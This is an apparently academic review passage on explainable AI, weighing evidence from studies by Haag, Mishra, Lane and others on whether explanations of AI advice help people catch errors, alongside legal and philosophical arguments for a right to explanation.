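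Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with algorithmic advice. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. For lunch, the app recommended salad. One group got no explanations. A second got empty ones, such as the claim that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by the algorithm". A third got explanations that mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was.

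| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |

This is weak evidence because each group had only ten people. Even if empty explanations had no effect on the choice of lunch, a gap of four or more between the first two groups would occur about 9% of the time. The salad may also have been the best choice for her diet, so the experiment measures compliance and cannot show that empty reasons make people accept wrong advice.

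Shymanski and colleagues ran a larger study with chess players recruited online. When players made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, they saw the best one. Some also saw an empty explanation ("This move is the most advantageous") and others a useful one ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The players then solved test puzzles without help. Those who had seen useful explanations did significantly better, averaging 0.129 on a score that rewards speed and few moves, against 0.102 for those who had seen empty ones. A company that only surveyed its users would have missed this difference, because players were about equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation.

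However, players who got no explanations were just as satisfied as the others, although Shymanski and colleagues had expected empty explanations to please people more than none. They suspect that the explanations annoyed players because the screen blurred whenever one appeared. So the study supports the sceptics' claim that satisfaction is a poor measure of quality, but not their claim that any explanation makes people happier.

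An explanation can even lower trust if it looks bad. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which participants underestimated the system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. This is worrying because participants were judging the system by how sensible its explanations looked, independently of how often they had seen it get the answer right.

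Narrative explanations from language models nearly always look sensible. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) added fluent narratives to forecasts of a household's electricity use and had two older language models, standing in for human readers, judge the forecasts. The narratives did not improve the models' accuracy on any of five tasks. They raised the models' confidence, apparently because of the amount of text rather than its content, and seemed to make it harder for them to spot unreliable forecasts from abnormal inputs. The study did not test people, so it doesn't show how narratives affect them, but it does give a reason to run the experiment with human readers.

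### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. For nearly a century they prescribed aspirin for pain without understanding how it worked, and for half a century they have used lithium to stabilise mood without being sure why it does. Evidence that patients do better on these drugs justifies their use.

Good explanations have also badly misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer. In one trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the control group.

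Babic and colleagues would treat medical AI much like drugs. A doctor can reasonably prescribe an approved drug without knowing anything about its trial, relying on the regulator and other experts who do. Cinà and colleagues reply that medicine does not treat every tool like a drug. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because the operator has to know how they can fail. Approval in one place is also weaker evidence for a model than for a drug. A pill contains the same substance everywhere, but the X-ray networks that DeGrave and colleagues audited did far worse at a new site.

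### Oversight rules that protect the system

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) extends the sceptical case to governments. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, in some cases partly through explanations. He concludes from earlier experiments that people are generally bad at judging when to override an algorithm, and that explanations can increase their trust even in wrong advice.

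If Green is right, such rules can be harmful as well as ineffective, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt a system that is not good enough. In *State v. Loomis*, one of his examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing despite its doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness. To address those doubts, it told judges to read a list of warnings and use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use scores that aren't allowed to change any sentence, and if they are allowed to, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

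Oversight rules also shift blame to the operator. When Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to buy and use the system should answer for the arrest. An explanation requirement could make it even easier to blame the operator, since a manager can say that the operator saw the reasons and should have noticed the problem.

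### What the sceptics would require instead

Their proposals fit together into a sequence that an agency or hospital could follow:

1. Decide whether an algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, and leave decisions to people where they need a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy.
2. Validate the model for the specific task on people it has not seen. Ghassemi and her co-authors want this done in as many different populations as possible, with evidence that marginalised groups do not fare worse.
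3. Test the model together with its users. Green suggests quick online experiments with lay people, followed by laboratory studies with practitioners. The agency has to show that decisions improve and that people can do the overseeing it expects of them.
4. For higher-risk medical devices, run clinical trials. Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask how a system performs "in the hands of its intended users".
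5. Keep monitoring after deployment, because both the cases and the users' habits change. Green would have agencies record overrides and check them for racial disparities.

Green also puts the burden of proof on the agency, which must publish its evidence and get approval from the public or an elected body before it starts using the algorithm. His model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent to use surveillance technology. He found no policy that required testing people and the algorithm together before deployment.

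This programme is compatible with openness. Green wants the source code and training data to be transparent, and Afroogh and colleagues would keep technical work on how models function. The programme also allows explanations to operators if a test shows that they help people catch more errors.

Few developers have run that test. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review of AI for kidney disease, found that none of the studies using methods such as SHAP or LIME had fully validated the explanations with clinicians. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* likewise reports that prospective studies of whether explanations reduce errors are scarce. But trials of the systems themselves were also rare when Babic and colleagues wrote. American regulators had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to an existing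 product, usually without requiring a trial. Dropping explanation requirements before such trials are common would remove one safeguard without providing the other.

### Faults that testing can miss

The subtitle of *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), a commentary on Babic and colleagues' article, is a question about whether to "explain" black boxes or test them. Cinà and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, since developers can do both. They also think testing alone is not enough. They argue that explanations can reveal bias against a subgroup, and that trials are slow and expensive, often recruit unrepresentative patients and can soon be out of date.

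A test of overall accuracy can miss a model's poor performance on a small group. Suppose a model is right for 60% of patients in a group that makes up 2% of the population, and for 95% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60% = 94.3%. In a test on 1,000 patients, it would make about 57 errors, compared with 50 if it were 95% accurate for everyone, and that difference could easily be chance.

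The sceptics would answer this by reporting results for each group, which works if somebody thinks of the right group. In this example, the model would fail for about 8 of the group's 20 patients, when one failure would be normal. But ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 possible combinations, more than there are patients in the test. An explanation can suggest which groups to check.

The asthma rule is a harder case for sceptics, because it was accurate for past patients and would have passed a test on asthma patients alone. They can fairly say that the hospital should instead have tested what happens to patients whom the model sends home. But such a trial would have revealed the fault through the deaths of asthma patients, whereas the researchers found it by reading the rule. Cinà and colleagues argue more generally that explanations let developers discard implausible models before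 a trial begins.

Monitoring has a similar weakness because it depends on knowing the outcomes. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults, and it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. If the model starts to fail in the meantime, strange reasons in its explanations could be an early warning.

The sceptics can accept much of this without giving up their main claim. Babic and colleagues say that researchers may find post-hoc explanations useful for improving a system, and Ghassemi and her co-authors accept them for studying a model's general behaviour. But they deny that a doctor with a single patient would have found the faults that inspectors found in the pneumonia and X-ray models. Cinà and colleagues think she sometimes could, at least with patient records, and want her to report suspicious reasons so that others can investigate. For that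 to work, she has to recognise a bad reason rather than feel reassured by being given any reason at all.

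## The view that explanations are owed to people whether or not they prevent errors

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher whose colleagues had been fired, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain. Part of her complaint would stand even if every rating had been accurate. People who share this view think that anyone whose job, loan or liberty depends on a decision is owed the reasons for it, even if explaining it prevents no errors.

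Most research on explainable AI is about how to produce explanations, and much less of it is about why anyone should have a right to one, as Jongepier and Keymolen point out in *Explanation and agency*.

### What people need reasons for

In *The Right to Explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases the right on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to those with power over them, and to pursue those interests under the rules they face. A loan applicant has to know the rules to do this well, whether she is telling a regulator that lenders should not use postcodes, saving for two years because savings count, or challenging a refusal that relied on the wrong balance.

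Vredenburgh adopts an account on which a right limits what decision-makers may do, so it has to protect a weighty and widespread interest, protect it better than the alternatives would, and impose only a tolerable burden. She thinks the interest is weighty enough in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and where some have authority over others. Punishment, for example, is legitimate only if people had a chance to obey the rules. The argument also applies to decisions made without computers. Her opening example is Kafka's *The Trial*, in which officials arrest and execute a man who never learns the charge.

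Vredenburgh uses the case of Kyle Behm to argue that people need reasons as well as evidence of unfairness, such as audit results. Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected every time after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest score. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, recognised possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have known how to interpret "red". They would also need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant to the job.

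The cost condition is harder to meet. A short explanation of a complicated model may be wrong, a full one may be unreadable, and writing one for each person would be expensive. Vredenburgh proposes requiring a general description of the rules, along with free experts who can help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

A general description of how a system works can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for overpaid benefits by spreading a person's yearly income evenly over the year. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second, the algorithm would have assigned her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she had no income and properly claimed benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with irregular work could show that their debts were wrong without knowing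 how the software had processed their own files.

### If explanations corrected no errors

If experiments found that loan officers catch no more mistakes when they see explanations, that would weaken the safety case for showing explanations to operators. Vredenburgh's argument would still hold, because it is about the applicant. Even if explanations made loan officers more gullible, the bank could stop showing explanations to the officers and still send them to applicants.

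Her view still depends on some facts about what explanations do. Correcting mistakes is part of self-advocacy, and she accepts that false explanations are useless or harmful to the people who rely on them. If explanations never helped anyone plan, comment on the rules or appeal, they would not protect the interest she bases the right on.

Legal philosophers have long disagreed about whether fair procedures matter only for their results. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) applies four theories to courts that use AI. The right-hand column of the table shows what each theory would imply if explanations corrected no errors.

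| Theory | Why people should be able to contest a decision | If explanations corrected no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Law and economics (Posner) | Procedures should minimise the combined cost of errors and of the procedures themselves | The duty is a cost with no return |
| Rights to a correct outcome (Dworkin) | A person whom the law favours should win, even if society loses by it | The duty has lost its purpose |
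| Dignity (Waldron) | A court must treat a person as a rational agent and hear her | The duty stands |
| Relational | The way officials treat people tells them whether they count as equals | The duty stands |

European human rights law already requires courts to give reasoned judgments. Few people would want to abolish that duty if a study found that judges who wrote down their reasons were no more accurate than judges who didn't.

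The dignity theory has a weakness. Some of the scholars whom Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss argue that an explanation need not be faithful, because human judges also have hidden motives and litigants argue with the reasons they are given. By that standard, a profiling system that singled out an ethnic group could be given a plausible explanation that left out ethnicity. The defendant would be heard, but she would be arguing against the wrong reasons, and the explanation would help to legitimise the system.

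Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, reject a general right to explanations. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh concedes that when there are very few routes to something people need, it can be better to create more routes than to give everyone detailed advice on competing for the existing ones.

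### Do people want reasons only to correct errors?

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tested whether people value procedures only for correcting mistakes. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather face. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. They also differed at random in whether a human made the decision and whether they offered an explanation, an appeal to a human, a human evaluation from the start or an independent bias audit.

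An explanation raised the chance that a participant would choose a system by 12.8 percentage points, and an appeal raised it by 15.6. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by 28.5 points.

Applicants valued an appeal about as much at a 10% error rate as at 30%. The researchers could rule out a difference of more than 3 points in either direction for appeals, and of more than 5 points for explanations. If applicants valued an appeal only because it could reverse a wrongful rejection, it should have been worth roughly three times as much at the higher rate. With an average effect of 15.6 points, that would mean about 23 points at the higher rate and 8 at the lower.

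The result counts against a simple error-correction theory, but it may have other causes. Applicants may doubt that an appeal would work at a company that makes so many mistakes, or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than its stated error rate suggests. The choices were also hypothetical, and appeals were free in the experiment. People can want something without having a right to it, so a survey can only indirectly support the view that explanations are owed, by showing that the interest is widespread.

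### Explaining an output and justifying a decision

The attribution "account balance −0.21" explains how a refused loan applicant got her score, but it doesn't justify the refusal. A justification would show why a balance of $4,000 is a good reason to refuse a loan of this size, and that the bank's rules and the law allow that reason. A decision can be accurately explained but unjustified, as when a model lowers someone's score because of her ethnicity. There may also be a good justification for a decision that played no part in producing it.

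Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that consumers need justifications, and that technical explanations alone are a "regulatory fiction" that satisfies the law on paper without helping anyone. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, or how someone reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, or the grounds for accepting it. Judges are not expected to describe the brain activity behind their rulings. But a Polish judge who relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert decided the matter, and Górski thinks a bank should not be able to simply say that a credit score did.

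Górski's legal argument concerns the EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023. Article 18(8) entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed their creditworthiness, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. It applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data, so it is broader than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. Górski also concludes that the directive displaces Article 86 of the AI Act for credit scoring, since Article 86 is only a fallback.

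A narrow reading of Article 18(8) would let a lender provide only a list of weights. Górski prefers a broad reading, under which the lender must set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them to the decision. He points out that the directive requires "significance" and "effects" as well as "logic", and that consumers have a right to express their point of view, which they can hardly use without arguments to answer. His reading is sensible, but the wording does not require it, since a lender could say that the significance of a score is simply how much it counted.

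Some lawyers also find technical explanations inadequate. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, for an imaginary credit decision, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They judged whether an explanation complied with the GDPR largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) similarly argue that people considering whether to contest a decision need to know what the system is for and how the organisation uses it, as well as how it weighs its inputs.

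Yet a justification cannot replace an explanation. If the model refused an applicant because of her postcode but the bank justifies the refusal by her low savings, she will gather bank statements to contest a reason that did not affect the decision. She needs the explanation to learn why she was refused and the justification to argue about whether the refusal was right. The EU Court of Justice requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied, which should limit how far a lender's stated reasons can differ from the ones the model used.

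Justifications are also easy to make up. Górski suggests that language models could write them from the case file and the output of technical methods, with a layer of logical rules to keep them accurate. He admits that such models can state false information as fact. The sceptics' worry about empty reasons is stronger here because a justification is meant to persuade. A judge's written reasons are worth more than a well-phrased letter partly because a higher court can examine them and overturn the ruling.

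### The Dublin court study

People do seem to accept bad news more readily when they get an explanation. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked (a process explanation), another read how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and a third got no explanation. A November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports these averages on seven-point scales:

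| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive trust (confidence that the process was reliable) | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Affective trust (emotional confidence in the process) | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process) or 4.33 (outcome) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. This fits the relational theory well, and also fits older research on courts without AI. In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), people who had experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more and were less inclined to protest against the ruling than those who had experienced an unfair one. The effect faded among participants who largely blamed external causes for the outcome.

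The changes were substantial, but the explanations did not make people content. Average cognitive trust ended just above the scale's midpoint, and participants were still inclined to appeal.

The sceptics could cite the study as evidence for their view. Trust rose even though nothing in the experiment established that the ruling was sound. A general description of how an AI system works gives someone little reason to think that it was right about her, yet it lowered her intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of how the system had reached its recommendation. No group received an empty explanation, so the study cannot show how much of the effect came from the content and how much from being given any reason at all.

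### When fewer appeals are a good sign

Appeals are one of the main ways courts correct mistakes, so a fall in appeals may mean that more mistakes go uncorrected. That depends on who stops appealing. In an invented example, a court issues 1,000 unfavourable rulings, of which 100 are wrong. Half of the losers appeal if they get no explanation, and the higher court always decides correctly.

| | No explanation | Explanations that reassure everyone equally | Explanations that help people judge the ruling |
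|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against right rulings | 450 | 360 | 330 |
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 50 | 40 | 70 |
| Total appeals | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong rulings left standing | 50 | 60 | 30 |

Both kinds of explanation reduce appeals by a fifth, but one leaves twice as many wrong rulings standing as the other. A court could not tell them apart if it counted only appeals or surveyed only trust.

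Defenders of explanations can fairly reply that the Dublin study did not vary whether the ruling was right, so it does not show that explanations discouraged anyone from a justified appeal. It also measured intentions in an imaginary case. Someone who has rightly lost and understands why can avoid months of expense and worry, and the court can hear other cases sooner. In the example, even the reassuring explanations prevent 90 hopeless appeals, but they leave 10 more mistakes uncorrected. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the rulings are about, and it would be hard to defend if the rulings sent people to prison.

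On Vredenburgh's account, an explanation that reassured everyone equally would fail the people who had been wronged, even if they felt respected. She thinks people need both explanations and appeals, because an explanation alone cannot overturn a decision, and an appeals process does little for people who do not know whether to use it. A follow-up experiment could test whether explanations reassure everyone equally by giving participants both sound rulings and rulings with known mistakes, then counting the appeals against each. If explanations reduced appeals equally for both kinds of ruling, a court could still owe people reasons, but it would also need to give them independent help deciding whether to appeal.

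## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

A loan officer who sees the reasons for each AI recommendation should reject more of the bad ones if explanations make operators safer, but accept more of both good and bad ones if explanations mostly build trust. Researchers have run dozens of experiments that help decide between these predictions.

The results bear on three claims about explanations: they make people follow AI advice more often, they make decisions more accurate, and they help people catch the AI's errors. As the invented loan example showed, the first two can be true even if the third is false. A simple measure of how well people tell right advice from wrong is the gap between *a*, the rate at which they follow right advice, and *b*, the rate at which they follow wrong advice. The gap is 100 points for someone who follows all the right advice and none of the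 wrong, and zero for someone who accepts advice at random. In the loan example, explanations narrowed the gap from 35 points to 22.5.

### A small gain in accuracy

Most of the pooled evidence is about accuracy. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments from 27 papers. Participants judged, for example, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a borrower would repay or whether a meal contained more than a certain share of fat. Haag compared people who had AI advice with explanations to people who had no AI (4,589 participants) and to people who had the advice without explanations (7,706 participants).

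Because the tasks differed in difficulty, Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference. This is the difference between two groups' average accuracy, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much participants' accuracy varies.

| Comparison | Standardised difference in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained AI against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained AI against unexplained AI, all experiments | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
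| The same, experiments at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, experiments at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.52 means the average person with an explained AI did better than about 70% of people with no AI. A difference of 0.09 means the same person did better than about 54% of people with an unexplained AI, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit of an explained AI therefore comes from its advice.

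Even the 0.09 is probably too high. Haag rated each experiment with a standard checklist for randomised trials. An experiment loses marks if, for instance, the researchers drop many participants from the analysis or do not say how they assigned people to groups. The benefit was larger in weaker experiments. Among the 17 experiments at low risk of bias, the difference was 0.05, which chance could easily produce. When Haag removed only the four experiments at high risk, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

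The form of the explanation made no clear difference. Feature attributions had a small positive effect (0.11), while examples of similar cases (0.07) and counterfactual explanations (−0.02) had no significant effect, but the three estimates were too imprecise to rank. The small average does not seem to be the result of many large benefits and harms cancelling out. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between experiments, and without them the average was still only 0.10.

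A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments from 74 papers, compared people who had AI help with people and AI systems working alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports that people with AI help did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. So where the AI is more accurate than the person, people often lose accuracy by overruling it, and anything that makes them overrule it less will tend to raise their scores.

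Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and explanations make people follow 5 percentage points more of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. Their accuracy rises by 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 5 = 2.5 points, even though they catch fewer of the model's errors. Haag's analysis covers only accuracy. It supports a very small gain in accuracy at most, and it cannot show whether explanations helped anyone catch more errors.

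### More reliance, including on wrong advice

Experiments that measure responses to right and wrong advice separately have often found that explanations make people accept more of both. In an early and influential study, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked participants to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive and to answer law school questions. The AI gave an answer and its confidence, and for some participants it also highlighted the words that supported the answer. According to Mishra and colleagues, the explanations made participants more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice.

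Other early results were mixed. Haag describes an investment game by Bauer and colleagues (2023) in which feature attributions sometimes led people to rely too much on wrong predictions about borrowers, and to do worse than people who saw only the predictions. But when Alufaisan and colleagues (2021) had participants predict incomes and reoffending, explanations written as decision rules did not change how people relied on the AI.

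More recent experiments use narrative explanations from language models. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable people find it) from its utility (whether it helps them reach a goal, such as deciding more accurately).

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) measured utility directly with 320 people recruited online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and half whether a secondary school student would pass a course. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67 to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the prompt. A quarter saw only the prediction. The others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive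 explanation, which appeared word by word to discourage skipping. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

The explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants who got neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its predictions. Persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. Extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing.

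Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could tell the difference to some extent. People who also saw explanations followed both kinds of prediction more often, and the increase was as large, and sometimes larger, for wrong predictions. The researchers had not committed to this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the overall rise in reliance. The pattern would explain why following a mostly accurate AI more often did not help, though the experiment cannot rule out a small gain. If people had followed 5 percentage points more of the advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, their accuracy would have risen by only 2 points, which is hard to detect with 80 people in each group.

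### The innovation challenge

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues ran a field experiment to test written rationales on a real screening task at MIT Solve, a platform that funds social enterprises. MIT Solve receives far more proposals than it can examine closely, so volunteers and staff first screen out the weak ones. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 proposals submitted to the platform's 2024 challenge on health equity. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

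The evaluators agreed with the AI much more often when they could see its recommendation. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, reports agreement of about 75% in both AI groups and 54% among evaluators who worked without AI and could agree only by coincidence. So the recommendation itself accounted for most of the effect, as in Haag's analysis. The narratives mattered mainly when the AI recommended rejection. In those cases, they made evaluators especially likely to reject the proposal.

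The researchers counted some of those rejections as mistakes because a panel of human experts disagreed with them. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the latest version of the paper as finding that recommendations without explanations improved decision quality and that narratives did not, "despite inducing higher compliance". Evaluators who read narratives rejected substantially more proposals that the panel would have advanced. The researchers think these evaluators relied on the text instead of checking the proposals themselves.

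The comparison with evaluators who had no AI is less settled. The 2025 version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues), reported that both AI groups did better than people working alone. In both versions, adding narratives did not improve on the recommendations alone. No one can be certain whether an early proposal deserves to advance, so an "error" here means a disagreement with the panel. According to Okoone, the narratives reduced the opposite mistake, advancing proposals that the panel would have rejected. That shift towards caution might suit a fraud investigator but probably not a funder looking for unusual ideas.

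An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage*, suggests when narratives persuade. The screening form had objective criteria, which evaluators could settle by checking facts, and subjective ones, which called for judgment. When the AI recommended failing a proposal on objective grounds, adding a narrative made no significant difference to how often evaluators followed it. On subjective grounds, they followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with a narrative. The effect was similar for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners, although "expert" here meant someone affiliated with MIT Solve, not necessarily a health specialist.

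The draft also contains a result that favours explanations. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to overrule it, particularly when they had a narrative. Perhaps the narrative gave sceptical readers something to check. But the researchers did not assign people to read closely, so evaluators who already doubted the AI may have clicked more to find grounds to disagree.

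These experiments give fairly good support to the claim that explanations, especially written ones, raise reliance. But Alufaisan and colleagues did not find this effect, and it was weaker for the most extreme narratives in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. Nourani and colleagues also found, with images, that explanations can reduce trust when they make little sense to people.

### Do people catch more errors?

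The claim that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong matters most for safety but has the least support. In another early experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested models whose workings participants could see. According to Mishra and colleagues, seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice its large errors, because they attended to the model's reasoning instead of the case. This result casts doubt on the view that openness helps operators. It cannot be blamed on an unfaithful post-hoc explanation, because the model's own workings were visible.

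Mishra and colleagues have since run an experiment and reported in unusual detail how well people detected errors in AI advice. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria photographs, technical details and asking prices from real used-car listings. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before but were not professionals. They decided whether the price of each of 16 cars was reasonable or too high, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts set the right answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a written explanation of the advice.

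| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (*a*) | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 40.0% | 37.7% |
| Wrong advice followed (*b*) | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Gap between *a* and *b* | 9.9 points | 12.3 points |
| Correct decisions | 62.4% | 65.4% |

Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 points, a statistically significant gain and larger than one would expect from Haag's average. The gain came from participants accepting more of the right advice, which added about 3.5 points. They also overrode slightly less of the wrong advice, which subtracted about 0.6 points.

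Overriding fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but the change was not significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of roughly 8 points to a rise of roughly 4, so the experiment does not establish whether explanations made people worse at catching errors or had no effect. The gap between *a* and *b* widened a little, as it would if judgment had improved, but this change was well within the range of chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations increased reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad. A more cautious reading is that any improvement in judgment was too small for an experiment of this size to detect.

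The participants also would have done better by always following the AI's advice. They overrode it in 30.5% of decisions, and the advice had been right in about two-thirds of those cases. The best of the four groups scored 66.9%, compared with the AI's 75%. Judged only by accuracy, explanations helped, and removing the human would help even more. But if the human is there to catch the AI's errors, one who always followed its advice would catch none.

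A second part of the experiment showed clearer harm. Before giving overall advice on each car, the AI had made one assessment from the photographs and another from the technical details. Half of the participants also saw these two assessments. They followed right advice more often than the other participants did (74.7% versus 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%). Both differences were statistically significant.

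All of this happened with cars on which the two assessments agreed, where showing the assessments cut the share of wrong advice that participants overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be just as accurate when its assessments disagreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Seeing the assessments disagree did not lead participants to override more errors.

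Another recent experiment shows how fragile the evidence on error detection can be. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes research by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only the probability that its answer was right. The researchers first called this a "persuasion paradox". In a retitled revision released in August 2026, they keep both percentages but report that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not quite significant (p = .055), and conclude that no single kind works best everywhere. The comparison is also better evidence that probabilities help than that explanations harm, since people might have caught few errors with the bare answer too.

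Some experiments do find a benefit. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2020), participants judged whether a meal contained more than a certain share of fat, and the AI supported its advice with pictures of similar meals. Haag reports that these pictures helped people detect the AI's errors and make better decisions. Mishra and colleagues report that visible inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. In both cases, the explanation gave participants a way to judge the answer, either by comparing meals or by noticing a contradiction. Explanations that only argue for the AI's advice may not give people a way to judge it.

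So explanations can help people catch errors, but there is no good evidence that they usually do. The experiments also have not established that explanations usually make people catch fewer errors. Three sets of results point mostly in that direction, but Marusich and colleagues' analysis was exploratory rather than planned, the results on wrongly rejected innovations rely on a panel's opinion, and the used-car results are not significant for explanations.

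### How far the experiments apply to real operators

One reason for the weak results may be that participants hardly read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right 73% of the time. Of the 283 people in the analysis, some got no explanation, and the rest saw how much each fact influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as highlighting, a bar chart or text.

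Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one of the explanations that told participants to choose the wrong answer to prove they were paying attention. Of those shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation. Most passed an ordinary attention test, and the AI's help raised their accuracy from 65.5% to 72.3%, so they were not simply careless. The researchers later decided that they had hidden the instruction too well.

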